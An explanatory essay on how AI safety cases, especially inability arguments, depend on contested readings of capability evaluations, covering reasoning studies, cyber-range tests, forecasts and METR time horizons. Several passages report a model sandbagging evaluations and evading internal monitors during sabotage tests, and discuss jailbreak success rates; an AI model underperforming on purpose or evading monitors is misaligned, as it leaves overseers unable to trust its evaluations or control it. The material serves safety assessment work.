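# Building AI safety cases that hold when people disagree about what models can do

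## What do people disagree about when they disagree about model capability?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough in a stated setting. Most of these systems are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and which then produce writing, computer code or instructions to other software one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A capability is anything a model can do under some set of conditions, such as finding a security flaw in a program. Developers and outside testers measure capabilities with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, further training or more computing time.

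A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a developer should have stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filtering outputs, limiting access or protecting the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model).

Many safety cases rest on a claim that the model cannot do some harmful thing, and the evidence is usually a test score. Informed people draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

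### Two readings of a test score

The pattern-matching view is that models succeed mainly by reusing patterns from training, so test scores overstate what they can do on unfamiliar problems. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the view its slogan and described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The strongest form of the view today is that a right answer does not show how the model reached it, and that training data covering much of the internet probably include a question similar to the one on the test.

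In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate recall from reasoning by changing a few words in each of 30 popular riddles so that the trick disappeared. For example, one riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday, and the answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human participants scored 50.5% and 80.5%. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to get the original right and less likely to get the altered version right.

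So a riddle that looks familiar can trigger a memorised response. The experiment is weaker evidence about what these models can do at their best, because the researchers ran all nine without the "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Even without it, one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the literal reading on the large majority of the altered riddles.

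On the reasoning view, models have general problem-solving ability that carries over to new tasks, so tests may understate what they can do. Lawrence Chan's *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) is a careful defence of this view and rejects the assumption that a system either has reasoning or lacks it. Chan argues that any agent with limited computing power relies on rules of thumb that worked before. A learner may start by memorising cases, then learn shallow rules and finally deeper ones that apply widely. The important question is how well those rules carry over to the problems one cares about. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) draws on psychology to add that many of the failures critics cite as proof that models do not reason have close parallels in human behaviour.

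Stated this way, the two views are closer than their slogans suggest. Chan agrees that models match patterns, and says that much of his own thinking feels like that too. How widely those patterns apply is still an open question, and anyone making a safety case has to answer it for one specific model and one specific harm.

### The Apple study and its critics

The best-known experiment in this dispute came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on four puzzles that an experimenter can make harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need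 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

The models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero past a certain size. Near that size they also wrote out less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

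Critics blamed the test. The most widely shared reply, Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, so models lost marks for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, and found that several of them could write a short program that solves the 15-disk tower. The reply is a questionable source, because Claude Opus wrote most of it and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. By the reply's own arithmetic, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, but most models failed before nine, which is evidence against the idea that they simply ran out of room.

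Chan's criticism holds up better. He reran the tower puzzle and found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong answer without working through the steps. He also noted that solutions to the three-pair river crossing are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, so a model that fails that puzzle is probably not reciting a memorized solution.

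Apple's researchers later dropped the unsolvable crossings and the tallest towers, and kept their conclusion. They replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move comes after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the model reaches any limit on length. In an independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, and it handled as many as 100 pairs. They then asked for the tower solution a few moves at a time, so that length could not be the obstacle, and the model still failed at around eight disks. Bad test design therefore explains the worst of the river-crossing results but only part of the tower results.

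The rest of the collapse is probably due to small random errors that add up, the explanation given in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026). Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently. It will finish the five-disk tower in about 73% of attempts (0.99³¹), the eight-disk tower in about 8%, and the ten-disk tower almost never. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, though the model has not changed. Accumulated errors would also explain why the procedure in the prompt did not help, since knowing the procedure does not make any single step more reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied a remedy that this explanation suggests. They split the puzzle into single moves, took repeated votes on each one, and completed a tower that needs over a million moves.

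Newer models have the same weakness, and a similar fix helps. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a task in which the solver recovers a hidden logical formula term by term, and each new term depends on all the terms before it. The formulas are random, so they can't have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows the number of correct answers when the model had to find the next term after 255 earlier ones. Random guessing would be right once in 220 tries.

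| Model | Without tools | With a tool that runs code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| Sol 5.6 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 completed |

An evaluator who left out the code tool would have recorded that the model could not do the task. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately exclude tools to study the model's own reasoning, which is a defensible choice for that purpose. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model apart from the software around it. His position is stronger for a safety case, because people who might misuse a model will give it whatever tools they have.

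### What the mathematics of 2026 settled

Mathematical results in 2026 refuted the claim that models can only recombine known answers. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of further results in October. The Navier–Stokes proof set off a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians and AI had each contributed.

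Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several separate checking programs. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used the old slogan to mock sceptics in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. No model could have looked up these answers, because nobody had found them before.

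Sceptics have since made narrower claims, some of them well supported. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the model for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge's own account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), is consistent with a partnership: he steered the search from a simpler setting toward the full problem, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore limited evidence about what models can do unsupervised. The need for expert guidance is less reassuring about misuse, where the concern is precisely that a skilled person will work with a model.

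De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, and that these proofs give none. They may be right about mathematics, but the objection has little bearing on safety, since a working cyberattack does damage whether or not anyone can explain it.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for a model, because a computer can check the result. A system can fail thousands of times without consequence and keep the one attempt that passes. Most work has no such checker, and Shojaee and colleagues concede that this limits what their own puzzles can show, since a simulator can grade those move by move. So people still dispute how reliable models are over long tasks, how well they handle messy, open-ended work, and how well test scores predict outcomes in the world.

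### Rival predictions

The two views matter to someone writing a safety case because they lead to different expectations, which the next table sets out. The table includes safeguards that a model learns in training, such as refusing dangerous requests.

| Question | Pattern-matching view | Reasoning view |
|---|---|---|
| What does a high score imply? | Possibly just that the test resembles the training data. Results on unfamiliar tasks will be worse. | Real ability, probably usable on tasks that the test left out. |
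| What does a low score imply? | The model lacks the ability, and will do no better in less familiar conditions. | Possibly weak elicitation. Better prompts, tools or more computing time may raise the score a great deal. |
| How fast may ability change? | Gradually, one field at a time, as developers add training data for it. | Quickly and in many fields together, even after release, as users add tools. |
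| Do safeguards learned in training carry over to new situations? | Poorly. A model may refuse a familiar request and comply with the same request in an unfamiliar form. | Perhaps well, since the model can apply the purpose of a rule to a new case. It may also be better at finding ways around the rule. |

The riddle experiment supports the pattern-matching account of high scores, and the code-tool experiment supports the reasoning account of low scores. Both accounts can be true of the same model on different tasks. The last row is an inference from the two views, and none of the experiments above tests it.

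A developer can't simply adopt the most cautious view, because no view is the most cautious about every risk. As the last row shows, someone who holds the pattern-matching view has reason to worry less about what a model can do and more about whether its trained refusals will hold.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts give a rough measure of the disagreement. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually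 all tasks before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of much slower progress, though for a different milestone. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) about when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

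The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The panel's milestone requires a product on sale, a limit on cost and the agreement of other panellists, while the AI Futures Project asks only about ability. The panel also answered before most of the year's results in mathematics. But the AI Futures Project's bar for ability, "top experts at virtually all tasks", is higher than the panel's 90th percentile, and the project still gives it a substantial chance of being met about two decades sooner, so differences in wording probably don't explain the whole gap.

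Neither group's record settles the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened about a year later. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by December the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on the same measure.

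The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Then METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

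## Which steps of a safety case depend on what the model can do?

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep each one up to date from early design until they retire the system.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The objective is the main claim, for instance that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Arguments break that claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

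A developer connects the top claim to the evidence mainly through decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a separate claim about each kind of attack. It works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested safely with a similar one that can. For example, "the model cannot find flaws in the software that runs a power grid" becomes "the model failed this set of flaw-finding tasks". This works only if a model that fails the tasks would also fail to find flaws in the power grid's software, and most of the disagreement about capability is about whether that is true.

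### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for safety into four types, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, just as the robber could not steal the diamond if he were a baby. A control argument is that restrictions prevent the harm, as jail would stop the robber. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended, like a robber who is now committed to obeying the law. A deference argument is that a credible AI adviser has judged the system safe, just as the diamond's owner might rely on a security manager's judgment.

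Inability is the simplest of these, and developers have relied on it most. In Clymer and colleagues' version it needs six claims:

1. A red team (people who play the part of the attacker) has worked out how users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity, and a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
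3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing while it learns, or while people modify it, for as long as the safety case applies.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as real attackers would be.

Only the third claim can come straight from a test. The others are judgements about how tests relate to the world, and people who disagree about capability will judge them differently.

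OpenAI made an argument of this kind in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone could download the model and retrain it, so before the release OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this improved the model, especially in biology, but left it on average below o3, an existing OpenAI model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal safety group concluded the model did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training tools.

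This is good evidence for the third claim but weaker evidence for the fifth, because OpenAI cannot recall the weights and others can keep training them with methods that nobody had in 2025.

### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for an inability argument. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government body now named the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, wrote it as a proof of concept covering the risk of cyberattacks. They did not apply it to an actual model. The table follows one branch of the template and adds what must be believed about the model's capability for each step to hold.

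| Step | Example from the template | Belief about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | With the model's help, a data analyst with little security knowledge attacks critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice hacker could. | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones. |
| Proxy tasks | Puzzles in finding and exploiting software flaws, with pass marks based on how people score. | A model that fails the puzzles would fail at a real attack. |
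| Evaluation setup | The model works through the puzzles as an agent, and a human tester steps in when it needs help. | Attackers will not find a much better way to use the model. |
| Result | The model scores below the apprentice's mark. | The score is close to the model's best. |
| Conclusion | This kind of attack poses no unacceptable risk if the developer releases the model. | The model's ability will stay below the mark after release. |

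**Risk model.** Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that fails those will probably fail the rest. This assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. The assumption is roughly right on the reasoning view, but it may be badly wrong on the pattern-matching view, which holds that models find tasks easy when they resemble the training data. A model could then fail the easiest scenarios and still be useful for an advanced attack that experts have documented in detail. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

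The reasoning view raises a different problem here, attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues leave these out of the tests and rely instead on watching for new attacks after release and on a plan for taking the system offline. In 2024 they considered the danger speculative.

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had planted no route for an attacker. The models received only a goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks. This is not a new class of attack, but it makes a list of known attacks look like a less complete guide to what a model might try.

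**Proxy tasks.** The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. They are easy to grade, but to set the pass marks, testers need to know how well people of different skill levels do without the model.

People who think models mostly match patterns worry about high scores, since solutions to similar puzzles may be on the web. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. Memorised material could explain some of that gap. But the new version may just be harder, since it was made because strong models were scoring too similarly on the old one. A score of 39% on recent flaws is also hardly evidence that the model lacks the ability.

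On the reasoning view, a low score may understate what the model can do. A set of puzzles fixes the target and usually the route, while a real attacker can look for the weakest of many systems and try any method. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks that the model does badly.

On the pattern-matching view, a low score can also be misleading. Suppose testers write new puzzles so that the model can't have memorised the answers. The model might fail all of them and still break into an old, neglected system whose flaws people have discussed online for years. So although unfamiliar tasks test reasoning well, they are a poor test of whether a model can repeat a known attack.

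**Evaluation setup.** Testers can let the model work alone, let it work with a human who helps when it gets stuck, or run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The setup most likely to understate what the model can do depends on which view is right. If models fail on unfamiliar tasks, a person who notices their mistakes could add a lot, and testing the model alone would miss this. If models reason well, an agent working alone may achieve far more than a beginner who asks a model questions in a chat window, and a chat-based uplift trial would miss that. Goemans and colleagues make this second point. On the first, AISI said that a human steering the agent could improve the results for Zero Energy, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

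**Result.** The reasoning view has its best evidence at this step. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human expert time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model can look incapable of the most serious work when it has only run out of tokens.

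AISI warns in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That could be enough to cross a capability threshold. AISI's average run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so the data analyst in the template, who has up to $1,000 to spend, could pay for about a hundred runs.

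The pattern-matching view also has some support at this step. On a benchmark of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A low score is therefore more likely to be misleading in cybersecurity than in a field where the model gets no feedback.

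A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. The tests pushed it to evade the monitors, so they are evidence that it can do this but little evidence of whether it would try unprompted. Goemans and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a check, since training on worked examples should bring out an ability that a model is hiding. They add that this can fail if the examples are poor, and that a hostile state may have better examples than the tester.

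The **conclusion**, the last step, turns a score from one week into a claim about months or years of use. On the pattern-matching view, the main danger after release is further training, which can supply the missing patterns. On the reasoning view, better tools or a larger budget may be enough to make the model dangerous. To allow for both, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer assume a year of improvement in prompts and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and try again), plus gains from additional training. Once the model has improved by that much, the developer must write a new safety case.

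The right size for the allowance is hard to determine. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer version. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety case for the early version would have needed an allowance large enough to cover that improvement.

### Opposite errors

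A simple formula shows how the two views turn the same score into different conclusions. Let S be the model's test score and A its real ability in the hands of attackers. Then

A = S − f + e + g

where f is the part of the score that comes from familiar test questions, e is what weak elicitation failed to bring out, and g is what people add after release. The inability argument succeeds if A is below the threshold. On the pattern-matching view f is large and the other two are small, and on the reasoning view it is the other way round.

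As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 60. Someone with the pattern-matching view sets f at 25 and e + g at 5, so they subtract 20 points from any score. Someone with the reasoning view sets f at 5 and e + g at 30, so they add 25.

| Test score | Ability on the pattern-matching view | Ability on the reasoning view | Is the model below the threshold of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 55 | Both say yes |
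| 40 | 20 | 65 | They disagree |
| 70 | 50 | 95 | They disagree |
| 85 | 65 | 110 | Both say no |

If the pattern-matching view is right, a score of 70 is a false alarm, and the developer pays for safeguards the model doesn't need. But if the reasoning view is right, the developer will wrongly treat a score of 40 as safe and release a model that can do the harmful thing. The second mistake is usually worse, and the developer can't undo it if the weights are open.

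Real ability is not a single number, and nobody can measure f, e or g with much confidence. The proxy tasks showed that f can be negative when the test is less familiar to the model than the real target. Still, the formula shows that the dispute matters only for scores in a middle range, here between 35 and 80. Below that range, an inability argument holds under either view.

### Why inability arguments weaken as models improve

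Models have been moving up through that middle range. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls its template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, and says that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds. When a model fails nearly everything, a developer can ignore small doubts about whether the tasks represent the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging, but these doubts start to matter near a threshold.

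Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong on practicality and on the confidence they can provide, but weak on how well they extend to more powerful systems. They expected these arguments to stop working eventually, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

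In cybersecurity, it took about two years for a model to become too capable for an inability argument. In the 2024 template, the first thing a safety case must rule out is that the model could raise a beginner to the level of an apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. By March 2026, AISI was reporting that the best models frequently completed apprentice-level tasks and occasionally completed ones that call for ten years of experience. By May, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main set on every attempt, even with the low token limit. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can no longer use an inability argument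 about cyberattacks for that model.

The argument can fail suddenly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. A safety case that relied on models failing this test would have easily held for Sol but could not have been used for either newer model.

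No human defenders were watching the test network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These are good reasons to doubt that the models could break into a well-defended company. But they aren't enough for an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model can't do the harmful thing, and a test that the model always passes can't show that.

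The problem is most serious for open-weight models. Clymer and colleagues say that control arguments require secure weights, since anyone who has a copy of the model can remove its restrictions. The safety case for an open-weight model therefore rests almost entirely on the model's inability to cause harm. Open models are also catching up. Among models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI found that open models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. In mid-2026 it found that the gap had narrowed.

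### Why safeguards still need an inability claim

Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, the safety case has to depend on safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, these include training the model to refuse, monitoring what it does, and setting stricter limits for users who seem risky. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

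Clymer and colleagues point out that a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, except that the task is getting past the safeguards. The developer still has to show that neither the users nor the model can do this.

The refusal rate alone can't show this for users. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with the 8.5% chance of success found in OpenAI's tests, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and monitoring might catch the attacker early. But if the safety case relies on monitoring, the developer also needs evidence that attackers can't get past it.

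AISI says that even an argument based on safeguards against misuse has to show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. OpenAI's tests make this harder to claim for Astra, which could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

So the disagreement about capability recurs over whether Astra's refusals hold and whether the model can evade its monitors. A model's failure to evade a monitor in a test is also a low score that better elicitation might raise.

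## Which evaluations give the same verdict under either view?

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know what will happen when people use it, not whether it "really" reasons. If a beginner uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the harm to patients is the same whether the model remembered the attack or invented it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suitable measure, which is how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already make possible.

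But a safety case also has to cover people and tasks that nobody has tested. What a model will do there depends on how it gets its answers, which the two views dispute. A developer who has seen a model fail 20 times still needs some theory of why it failed before promising that it will fail again. Every evaluation leaves something to theory, but those that measure something closer to the harm leave much less.

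One way to compare evaluations is to ask people on both sides, before a test, what they would conclude from each possible result. The table compares five kinds of evaluation this way, starting with the kind whose results the two sides would interpret most differently.

| Evaluation | Likely doubt on the pattern-matching view | Likely doubt on the reasoning view |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | A high score may come from familiar questions. | A low score may come from weak elicitation. |
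| Altered or unseen problems | Real targets may be more familiar than the test, or much messier. | A low score may still come from weak elicitation. |
| Long tasks done by agents | The agent may succeed only on tidy tasks that a computer can check. | The agent may have lacked tools, time or money. |
| Uplift trials | The help may not extend to tasks outside the trial. | Participants may have used the model badly, or the model may be out of date. |
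| Observed effects in use | Something other than the model may have caused the change. | Users may not have found the best uses yet. |

From the third row down, a clear success should persuade both sides that the model is useful for that kind of task. Failures, which inability arguments rest on, are harder to agree on because better elicitation might have changed the result.

### Whether a test measures what it is named for

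Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" is also such a trait, whereas an observer can count the beginners who completed a laboratory task with the model's help, so there is less to argue about.

Many published tests are weak on this point. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (published test sets for comparing models) from six leading conferences. Of the articles, 78% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned ideas with many competing meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical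 tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

These percentages are rough, since two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They describe academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and developers' private tests of dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

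Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles large numbers. Biology has a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, existing benchmarks rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so they may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI built a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data to fill the gap.

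Researchers can check part of this with statistics. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a virology test ranked models in the same order as a test of tax law, it would probably be measuring general ability. But even a set of virology tests that met both conditions might not predict what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

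### New problems

Testing models on new problems they cannot have seen removes most of the worry about memorised answers, and the models of late 2026 do well on such problems. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

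Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that test how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar skill. On the 25 public games, it used 64% fewer actions than the human baseline. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) that several early testers found the model nearly unusable, and that one test ran for seven days without progress.

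A few complaints are weak evidence, but a more systematic comparison supports them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's own capability index. So a high score on new problems is good evidence that a model isn't simply recalling answers, but it doesn't show that the model can do long, untidy work.

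### Long tasks done by agents

METR has made the best-known attempt to measure longer work. It rates a suite of software tasks by how long they take human experts, as AISI does for cyber tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

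The standard calculation assumes that the odds of success fall at a steady rate as tasks get longer. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b controls how fast success falls off. Suppose for illustration that b is 1 and the horizon is 10 hours. The model then has a 50% chance on a 10-hour task, an 80% chance on a task of 2.5 hours, and a 5% chance on a task of 190 hours. A company that wants dependable work would look at the 80% figure. An attacker who can cheaply try again might care more about the 5% figure, which is 76 times as long.

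Statisticians have found problems with the individual estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

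*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which helps forecasters, who need the trend. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for anyone who sets a capability threshold in hours, since a threshold of 10 hours could really mean anything from about 4 to 23.

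A test set becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on what the model could do. When a model fails few tasks, the estimate of its ability depends heavily on the curve the analyst assumes. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. A saturated test can supply only a lower limit on ability, so it can't support an inability argument, which needs an upper limit.

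METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models have kept improving exponentially on some tasks but are weaker where success takes judgment. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, though the newest models are getting closer. Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

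Experts have to mark such tasks by hand, which is slow, and they may disagree. For the longest tasks, METR sometimes has no reliable measurement of how long a human takes and relies on an expert's guess.

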